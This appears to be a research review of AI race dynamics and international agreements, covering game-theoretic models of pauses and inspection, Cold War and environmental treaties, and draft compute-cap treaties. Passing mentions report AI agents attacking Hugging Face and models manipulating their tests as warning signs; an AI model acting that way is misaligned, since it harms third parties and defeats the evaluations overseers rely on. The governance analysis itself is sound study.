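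In general, to deter cheating, the chance of detection must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the penalty. The gain here is 1, so with a penalty of 4, a detection rate just above one quarter would be enough. A penalty smaller than 1 would deter nobody, even if inspectors caught every cheat.

Inspection does not guarantee that the states will cooperate. If the only penalty is that the other state goes back to racing, a state that is already racing has no penalty left to threaten, so it is still a stable outcome for both to race. Inspection also costs money. Each state gets 3 from joint restraint and 2 from a race, so a state won't sign if its share of the cost is more than 1.

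States may also restrain themselves because they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose each state holds back until the other races, and then races in every later round. A state that races first gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round, so restraint is the better choice if the chance of each further round is above one half. This reasoning fails if the first successful breakout, meaning a secret or sudden move past the agreed limit, settles the race for good.

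### Rivals, enmity and what they know about each other

Developers choose how careful to be as well as whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice of how careful to be. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

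A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival winning safely is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. With n teams, enmity e and capability ranging from 0 to μ, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher μ means more safety, because winning then depends more on capability and less on cutting corners.

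Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the probability of disaster when teams know only their own capability and when they know everyone's. The table shows the results when μ is 2.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

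More information can make a disaster more likely. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race, so it has less reason to cut it. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team has a reason to cut safety, but the winner is likely to have done so only if all the teams are weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close behind. For two teams with the values in the table, this creates a greater risk of disaster than when each team knows only its own capability.

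There are exceptions. If enmity is low and risk-taking matters more than skill, a race in which everything is public can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own capability. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

### Later race models

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the strong assumption that the team with the highest score always wins and makes winning a matter of probability. In a highly decisive race, a tiny lead almost guarantees victory, while in a less decisive one, a state that is behind can still win by luck. Decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting safety a little greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

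When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they are far apart, or cut back on safety to win if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only when the race is highly decisive. Nobody knows how decisive a race to build advanced AI would be.

Another version of the model covers races in which the loser's work, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Both states then take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This version seems closer to frontier AI, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone having won a race.

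Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical cases. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated how many long-range missiles they had. American officials believed they were behind, so they built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The researchers picked one case for each combination of small or large gap and public or private information, so the cases don't test the model.

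These results are a reason for caution about publishing how capable each country's best AI models are, but they are not an argument against inspection. An inspector could confirm that a developer has stopped a training run without revealing how good its AI model is, and neither game-theoretic model covers that kind of information.

Rewards can also support restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager describe a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides can prefer to keep such a pact even if no one enforces it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a laggard won't use a risky technology before catching up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable.

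### Li Gan's model of a pause

An agreement that deters cheating when governments sign it may no longer deter it a year later. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how this can happen between a leading country and a follower that agree to stop improving their most capable AI but continue safety research.

#### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

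The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means copying what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

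During the pause, neither country's AI advances, but both countries' stocks of chips keep growing, and compute doubles every six months in the model. A follower that starts cheating later can put more compute into its secret programme, so it catches up faster. Catching up takes 12 months if the cheating begins at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it begins after a year and 5.7 months if it begins after two. The leader has that long to discover the cheating and respond, so its time to act shrinks even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

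#### What monitoring must achieve and what it may cost

Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both cooperate, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other doesn't respond in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. These payoffs rank in the same order as in the first game, so both countries would race without monitoring.

If the leader detects a breakout in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheating country gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Successful cheating gains the country 0.7 over complying, and being caught lowers its payoff by 2.2. By the rule for inspection, the chance of timely detection must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Monitoring at this level makes cheating unattractive, but a country that tried it anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

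The less time there is to detect cheating, the more intensive and costly monitoring must be to reach a 32% chance of detection. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will pay at most 1.5 for monitoring. At the price Gan chose, that buys monitoring that takes 6.9 months to reach 32%. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth, so cooperation cannot be sustained.

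#### Two ways to make the agreement last longer

The countries could agree to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this lowers the chance of catastrophe by 32%. He applies that reduction to the 10% risk the game assigns to cooperation, bringing it to 6.8%. Cooperation is then worth 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. A response time of 5.4 months is now enough, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

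If monitoring costs half as much instead, about 3.5 months is enough, and cooperation lasts through month 31.8. The game stops applying then, without cooperation having broken down, because only about four months of the 36-month pause remain and the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up.

#### Which assumptions produce the dates

Gan says the dates depend on his inputs and are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. He took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the rate of diffusion to match them. He chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring himself. He also assumed that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats.

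| Change to the main example | When cooperation can be sustained |
|---|---|
| None | To month 18.9 |
| Verified, matched safety research | To month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | To month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | To month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | To month 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not 50% | To month 10.8 |
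| The follower's time to respond to a leader's breakout also shrinks | To month 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research | Never |
| The game uses the simulation's own catastrophe risks | From month 6.1 to month 10.4 |

The last row gives the most reason to doubt month 18.9. The game assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race and 10% if they cooperate, but Gan's simulation gives 80% and 2.3%. At an 80% risk, the leader would rather let the follower break out than restart and make the race even more dangerous. The follower therefore has no reason to fear a response, and no amount of monitoring deters it. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and after 6.1 months the threat to restart becomes believable.

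The dates also assume that a country loses something important as soon as its rival passes it. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's breakout would therefore be decisive only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, perhaps for military reasons.

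The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes that the United States and China pause for five years, and none of the dates in the table comes near 60 months. Plan A's supporters would need to explain how monitoring gets cheaper or how response times stay long enough, though this isn't a forecast that the plan would fail.

### Agreements between states that don't trust each other

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the United States and China could agree to slow down without trusting each other. In her view, restraint makes sense when each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman used to chair a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering.

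She would have the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid increase in the amount of AI research done by AI, or models getting better at manipulating their tests. When the signs showed dangerous capabilities approaching faster than safeguards, developers would slow or pause specified work. Since perfect verification is impossible, she wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement is the rational choice.

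The inspection game supports her view. State A can think B is thoroughly dishonest and still restrain itself, as long as both know that inspectors would probably catch a cheat and that the penalty would follow. In the assurance game, A has to be more than two-thirds sure that B will restrain itself. A can be that confident if it knows B would lose by cheating, even if it has a low opinion of B's government.

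Some trust is still necessary. Both sides have to trust the inspectors' findings and believe that the other would carry out the penalty. They also have to expect each other to comply, because a race between them can remain a stable outcome even when monitoring is good enough.

Inspection may endanger the country that accepts it. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that inspectors can count explosives without making them less useful, but a cyber weapon loses most of its value once a rival knows about it. They find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, not the harm from exposing secrets. If that harm is large, the participants would pay for less monitoring, and cooperation would end earlier than his dates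 suggest.

This is probably the strongest argument against Wagman's position. Governments that dislike each other can still accept inspection, but only if they believe inspectors won't learn things a rival could use against them. How well methods of checking AI development can protect those secrets depends partly on engineering.

### Objections to the models

#### States are not single actors

The two-state games treat each government as one player with fixed preferences. In real governments, ministries can have conflicting goals, and elections replace the people who made a promise. In the United States, the Treasury Secretary leads the AI talks with China, while the Commerce Department issues the rules that restrict China's access to chips. A Chinese official who believed the current American president's threat to restart development might not believe the same threat from the next president.

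This makes cooperation harder than it is in the games, but the inspection rule still applies. A good agreement would have to make cheating unattractive to each successive government.

#### Companies make many of the decisions

Companies build frontier models, and they care about profits and investors as well as national security. Roussel and colleagues defend using two players because very few countries have the necessary compute and talent. That is reasonable for modeling a treaty, but it leaves out the race between American developers, which would continue even if China stopped. Gan acknowledges that his game doesn't solve for the choices of companies and governments together.

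The model by Armstrong and colleagues suits companies better, because its teams can be firms and it allows any number of them. The inspection rule also applies to companies, which will obey a national limit if the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught is greater than what they would gain by cheating. A government that can't meet this condition can't credibly promise other countries that it will show restraint.

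#### The payoffs are guesses

Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and to strategic control. The choice between the race game and the assurance game has the same problem, because it depends on beliefs that the mathematics can't test. A government faces a prisoner's dilemma if it thinks the winner takes everything and the risk of disaster is small, but not if it thinks that racing, even alone, would probably end in disaster.

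Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American government that raced because it assumed China was racing could provoke the race it feared. In September 2025 the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment, which is some evidence against their view. But this was a company's plan, so it is weak evidence of how the Chinese government weighs the risks.

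The exact thresholds, including two-thirds, one half and month 18.9, are unreliable because the payoffs are uncertain. The directions of the effects are more reliable, since a bigger penalty or better detection makes cheating less attractive under almost any numbers. The response time in Gan's model also shrinks regardless of the payoffs, because compute grows during the pause, and he treats that growth as outside the agreement's control. If the two countries also limited new chips and data centres, and inspectors could count them, the response time would shrink more slowly.

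## What earlier treaties show about agreements between rivals

The game-theoretic models use payoffs that researchers had to guess. Earlier treaties provide a different kind of evidence because the governments that negotiated them had something real to lose. The table compares five cases, including the Baruch Plan of 1946, which never became a treaty.

| Case | Trigger | What the leading states wanted | Verification | Incentives to join | Time to signature | Outcome |
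|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | The bombing of Hiroshima, 1945 | US: keep its bombs until controls worked; USSR: build its own | An international body would own dangerous nuclear plants | Shared civilian nuclear energy | Never signed | Soviet bomb in 1949, then an arms race |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Fear that many states would get the bomb | Both superpowers: keep it from others | International inspectors | Civilian nuclear help; a promise of disarmament talks | 6½ years, to July 1968 | Nearly universal, but four nuclear-armed states are outside |
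| Biological Weapons Convention | American renunciation, 1969 | US: ban what it had given up; USSR: keep its weapons secretly | None | Few | Under 4 years, to April 1972 | A large secret Soviet programme |
| US-Soviet arms treaties | A costly race between near equals | Limit the other side's weapons | Satellites, then mutual inspections | Matching limits on the rival | 2½ years (SALT I) to 9 years (START I) | Caps, then deep cuts; the last treaty expired in February 2026 |
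| Montreal Protocol | Evidence of damage to the ozone layer | Rich states: avoid skin cancer at modest cost | National reports and air samples | A fund, extra time and trade bans | 2½ years, to September 1987 | Near-total phase-out |

### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, a group of American officials and scientists proposed an international authority with a worldwide monopoly on the most dangerous nuclear work, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. They did not think inspection alone would be enough. International inspectors now rely on the method the group rejected, according to an account of the plan by the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear site.

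Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, presented the plan to the UN on 14 June 1946, after adding penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the authority could ensure that no other state could build one (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban first and enforcement afterwards.

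Either order would have left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its own programme and opened its territory while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed without knowing whether anyone else was building a bomb. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals on 31 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but they could not pass the Security Council because the Soviet Union had a veto there.

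A better sequence might not have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Soviet cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that he approved a proposal for international inspection bodies in November 1946, after his foreign minister reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position because it didn't address control. The Wilson Center's historians caution that this doesn't mean he thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb. A government can therefore propose inspection in public with no intention of accepting it.

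The Americans were not very flexible either. They disagreed among themselves about the veto, but according to the Department of Energy's history, they did not consider concessions on the overall plan.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union found it easier to agree on limits to other countries' nuclear weapons than to their own. Ireland sponsored a UN resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons in December 1961, and China's first test in October 1964 made the problem more urgent. The main obstacle to a treaty was an American proposal for a NATO nuclear force that would include West Germany. Once the United States dropped it, the two sides could present identical drafts in August 1967, and they opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature on 1 July 1968.

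In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their civilian nuclear material. In return they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. The bargain is unequal, and many members complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of it. France and China did not join the treaty until 1992.

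The inspectors have a mixed record. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq, a member in good standing, had run a secret weapons programme, partly next to sites they regularly visited. Inspectors had concentrated on the places that governments declared, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement giving them wider access. In 1992 they found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, but other governments could not agree on a response that stopped North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

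Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than American officials feared in the 1960s. It is hard to know how much the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contributed to this, because many members had no plans for a bomb, and India, Israel and Pakistan, which did want one, never joined.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

In August 1968 Britain proposed banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones. President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons in November 1969 because he had concluded that the United States didn't need them alongside its nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union first insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time, but dropped this condition in March 1971. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force three years later.

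The negotiators left out inspections, partly because a factory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments of the Biological Weapons Convention, and it violated the treaty on an enormous scale. Within about two years of signing, its leaders set up Biopreparat, outwardly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, to hide weapons work. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the extent of the programme only after a senior scientist defected to Britain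 in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

In terms of the inspection game, both the chance of detection and the penalty for cheating were close to zero. Inspectors might have raised the chance of detection, but they might not have found much. The United States, Britain and Russia agreed on mutual visits in 1992, but Russia never opened its military biological sites.

A later attempt to add inspections to the convention ended in July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors wouldn't catch cheats and might expose commercial and defence secrets. The convention still has uses. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a study of the rules for companies that sell made-to-order DNA, suggests that the convention already provides a legal basis for requiring these companies to screen orders, but that governments would find it hard to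 agree on new duties.

### The hotline and the US-Soviet arms treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union began by agreeing to set up a direct communication line. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, leaders' messages could take half a day to arrive and be decoded. American officials had suggested a direct line before the crisis, and the two governments signed the agreement on 20 June 1963. The line carried text rather than speech so that neither side had to rely on a hurried translation.

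The hotline proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces had attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and the United States sent aircraft towards it from a carrier in the Mediterranean. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an intervention in the war. Johnson knew where he had sent the aircraft, but officials using the US-China incident channel may not know what an AI agent is doing.

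The 1963 hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union did not limit either side's weapons. The two governments agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later, but they had been negotiating one for years, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them into both agreements. The first limits on long-range missiles took another nine years.

#### Limits that matched existing plans

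The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969 and signed two agreements in May 1972. By then each side could destroy the other, and both faced heavy spending on missile defences. Each used its own satellites to check the other's compliance, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites. This let each side count the other's missile silos without on-site inspections.

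The first agreement, SALT I, required very little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) point out in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that it froze land-based missile launchers when the Americans were building none and the Soviets could finish those under construction. Both sides could still improve their missiles and add more on submarines. SALT II, which the United States never ratified, required real reductions in launchers but would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%. Much of that growth would have come from putting several warheads on one missile, which a limit on launchers does not prevent.

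The two governments later agreed to deeper cuts. They signed the INF treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, six years after talks began, and had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The START treaty, signed in July 1991 after nine years of negotiation, cut the missiles and bombers it covered by about 30% and their warheads by about 40%.

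Downs and colleagues doubt that even these treaties show how much rivals can agree to. The Soviet political system was collapsing, they argue, so the government might have cut its arsenal without a treaty. This objection is fair for START but weaker for the INF treaty, which Mikhail Gorbachev signed while the Soviet Union was still intact, though he had already changed its foreign policy a great deal.

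Detecting a violation did sometimes get it corrected. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The Soviet government denied the violation for six years, then admitted it and dismantled the radar. But the treaties lasted only as long as governments wanted to keep them. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, and left the INF treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in New START, the last agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, three years before it expired.

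### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. Governments signed a general convention in Vienna in March 1985, and two months later British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. On 16 September 1987 the first countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which set limits on CFCs.

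The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978 and expected the health benefits of a treaty to far exceed its costs. DuPont, the largest producer, began to support international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the substitutes. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* reports that some researchers describe ozone as a "benign" problem for European countries too, meaning that their interests were nearly identical.

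The problem was harder for China and India, where hundreds of millions of people were about to buy their first refrigerator. Neither country signed in 1987. The negotiators had expected some countries to stay out, so the protocol restricted trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the protocol by 1990, and later also products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would lose most of its export market for these goods.

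That threat was not enough by itself. In London in June 1990, members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. They set it at $160 million for the first three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got ten more years than rich ones to make their cuts.

Rich countries had phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010, and every UN member eventually ratified the Montreal Protocol (*Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*). *Lessons for COP30*, an Earth.Org article, puts the overall reduction in ozone-depleting substances at 98%.

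Researchers disagree about how much of this the protocol caused. In 1996, Downs and colleagues cited two economic studies which concluded that the first signatories had mostly agreed to what they would have done anyway, and noted that most of the early reductions came before ratification. But developing countries did not have to make any cuts until later, and the criticism applies better to the United States and Western Europe than to China, whose CFC production was still growing when it joined.

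Members report their own production, but anyone with the right instruments can sample the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

### Statistical studies of what treaties achieve

Famous cases can be chosen to suit an argument, so it helps to look at many treaties together. Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues reviewed the statistical evidence in a 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They screened 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, as Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. About 82 of these studies reported enough detail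 to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Poirier's interview in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

The studies measured very different outcomes, including trade and torture. To combine their results, the researchers converted each one into a z-statistic, which expresses how far a result lies from zero relative to its margin of error. A z-statistic shows whether there is evidence of an effect, but it is a poor guide to its size, because a small effect can produce a high z-statistic when the sample is large.

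Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. In those five areas, treaties did better if they had enforcement mechanisms, which let a court, committee or other authority impose a specific penalty such as a fine or expulsion. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. The study's protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that the researchers planned in advance to compare treaties by enforcement and policy area, so they are less likely to have found the enforcement result by testing one feature after another.

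Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. This would count against most of the AI agreements governments have signed so far. Poirier and Hoffman also find signs that treaties achieve more when fewer countries negotiate them, which slightly favours talks between two governments over talks at the UN.

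The review provides less evidence about arms control than its conclusion suggests, because it included only treaties among three or more countries. That leaves out the US-Soviet agreements, which are the closest precedent for a deal between the United States and China. Those agreements had no courts or fines to enforce them, but if one side cheated, the other could build more missiles. The average for environmental treaties can also hide a success like the Montreal Protocol.

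Trade agreements may be a special case because they are fairly self-enforcing. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that countries in the World Trade Organization exchange concessions, so each has a direct interest in challenging any other that breaks its promises. By contrast, one state acting alone can spoil a disarmament agreement for everyone, which is why independent inspection matters so much for such agreements.

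#### The problem that states choose their treaties

A high rate of compliance may only mean that the treaties were easy to keep, since governments tend to sign treaties they expect to keep. Downs and colleagues compare governments to school orchestras. An orchestra that has had its rehearsals cut can still play with few mistakes if it switches to easier music, so counting mistakes won't show whether rehearsals matter.

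They use a model to illustrate that treaties need more enforcement when they require more of their members. In the model, two countries lower their tariffs and punish cheating by raising them again. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a punishment lasting only two periods, but even a permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

The choice to join also distorts statistical comparisons between members and non-members. Simmons found that countries which accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments were less likely to restrict them. Von Stein reanalyzed the evidence in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) and tried to account for why countries accept the rule, and most of the effect disappeared. Simmons and a co-author disputed this, and the argument was never really settled.

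Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, tested how bad the problem is. They added membership of the World Trade Organization or its predecessor, GATT, as a possible cause in 94 statistical analyses from 16 published studies on subjects with little connection to trade. Membership appeared to have a statistically significant effect about 34% of the time, compared with the 10% or so expected by chance. It appeared to raise life expectancy by about 2% and to reduce torture. A treaty on trade in endangered species seemed to cut infant mortality by 8.1%. The usual statistical remedies did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

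In the review, Poirier and Hoffman report that GATT had two of the largest intended effects on social outcomes, reducing child labour and easing migration. These results are open to doubt because they look rather like the effects that Chaudoin and colleagues found where there should have been none.

It is less clear that selection explains the failures. Countries that would behave well anyway are usually the keenest to join, which should make treaties look better than they are. If so, the finding that most treaties have no effect is stronger than it seems. Human rights treaties may be an exception. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign them for diplomatic credit, which could make a harmless treaty look harmful. Like the other findings, the one on enforcement could reflect selection, since governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

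### How far AI resembles these cases

Private companies build frontier AI, whereas governments owned the missiles that earlier treaties limited. The ozone case is the closest match, because a few companies made most CFCs and their support helped persuade governments. But DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs. A company asked to stop building more capable AI has no obvious substitute to sell, and the armed forces that want to use that AI have no obvious substitute for it.

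AI also has far more civilian value than a missile, as do nuclear energy and biology, where negotiators banned the weapons and allowed everything else. This worked better for nuclear energy than for biology because making bomb material requires large plants and rare ingredients that inspectors can measure. The same frontier model can write a bank's software and help someone break into it, so inspectors couldn't separate good models from bad ones by looking at what they are made of.

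Delay is a serious problem. The quickest treaty in the table took about two and a half years, and limits can be out of date by the time they take effect. SALT limited launchers, but engineers then put more warheads on each missile. A cap on compute could fail in the same way if developers learned to get more from each chip. Rendall and colleagues expect such improvements will eventually allow dangerous systems to run on widely available hardware. The Montreal Protocol offers a partial solution. Its members can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone, without ratifying a new treaty, and they did so repeatedly in the 1990s.

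The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on copying. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them onto a hard drive, so deleting a model doesn't guarantee it is gone the way destroying a missile does. Biological weapons are closer, because a small sample can be grown into a large stock, and the treaty covering them is the one with the worst record of cheating. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who was ahead.

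The best reason for optimism about verification is that few companies make advanced chips. Uranium enrichment was also once limited to a few sites, and the 1946 proposals for controlling atomic energy also relied on controlling raw materials. Unlike the uranium supply, though, the chip supply is itself part of the dispute between the rivals, because a large share of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims.

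The danger was also easier to see in the earlier cases. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* notes that the world had seen nuclear weapons destroy cities before anyone tried to control them, and that future technologies may come without such a warning. It says that a spectacular technology and a sense of international crisis make radical proposals possible. The Baruch Plan had both and still failed, so these conditions may be enough for a proposal to be made but not for it to be adopted.

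During the Cold War, the United States also helped the Soviet Union without a treaty. Rendall and colleagues report that it shared information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither side gained if the other lost control of a bomb. The researchers argue that the same applies to methods for keeping AI under control.

### What recurs in the treaties that held

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Montreal Protocol and, for a few decades, the main US-Soviet treaties all worked reasonably well. In each, the leading states wanted most of what the treaty required of them before they signed. Others could check compliance by measuring nuclear material, photographing silos or sampling the air, without learning many secrets. Members also got something outsiders did not, whether nuclear technology, money, access to markets or a limit on a rival.

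The Baruch Plan lacked a shared desire for limits, since Stalin wanted a bomb more than he wanted to prevent an American one. The Biological Weapons Convention lacked a way to check compliance. Drafters of an AI treaty could probably find rewards for joining fairly easily, such as chips, models or money. They have much less control over whether Washington and Beijing want limits, and checking a model without exposing its secrets is partly an unsolved technical problem.

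Five cases cannot show that these features cause treaties to succeed. The cases were chosen because they are well known, and four involve the same two superpowers during the same rivalry. The features also tend to occur together. Governments that want an agreement are more willing to let inspectors in, so a treaty with inspections might have held without them. People have drawn lessons from the Baruch Plan before. A foreword to *The Baruch Plan*, a House Foreign Affairs Committee study issued after the 1972 agreements, said that understanding why the plan failed should help American negotiators prepare for SALT II, which the United States never ratified.

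The pattern is fragile, because a sixth case, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, does not fit it. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their largest warships. Each wanted to avoid an expensive race, and warships are big enough to count. Judging by the other cases, the treaty should have held, but Downs and colleagues report that Japan broke the rules systematically and often secretly, that one of its cruisers was 20% heavier than announced, and that two American aircraft carriers came to about 36,000 tons under a limit of 33,000. American officials missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics discouraged them from responding to those they knew about. Even so, the signatories built almost no new battleships for more than a decade, until Japan let the treaty lapse at the end of 1936.

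## Draft treaties to limit frontier AI and the means of checking compliance

Most draft treaties on frontier AI limit the amount of computation used to train a model because it is measurable, much as the Washington Naval Treaty limited warships by weight. Before training a model, a developer can estimate how many calculations the training will take, but nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do. The usual unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single step of arithmetic.

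Researchers and campaigners wrote these drafts, and no government has adopted one. The drafts are still useful for examining, clause by clause, what governments would have to give up and whether anyone could check their compliance.

### Four kinds of limit

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed banning any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (a million billion billion operations). Models trained with between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would be legal but regulated. The treaty would take effect 60 days after two states had ratified it, so the United States and China could bring it into force by themselves.

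*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty that uses a compute threshold only as a first filter. AI safety institutes or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold during development. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management.

The longest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with today's methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable. People could keep using existing models.

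A narrow red line would forbid one use or ability of AI and leave the rest alone.

| | Global compute cap | Conditional treaty | Agreement against premature superintelligence | Narrow red line, such as AI-built biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
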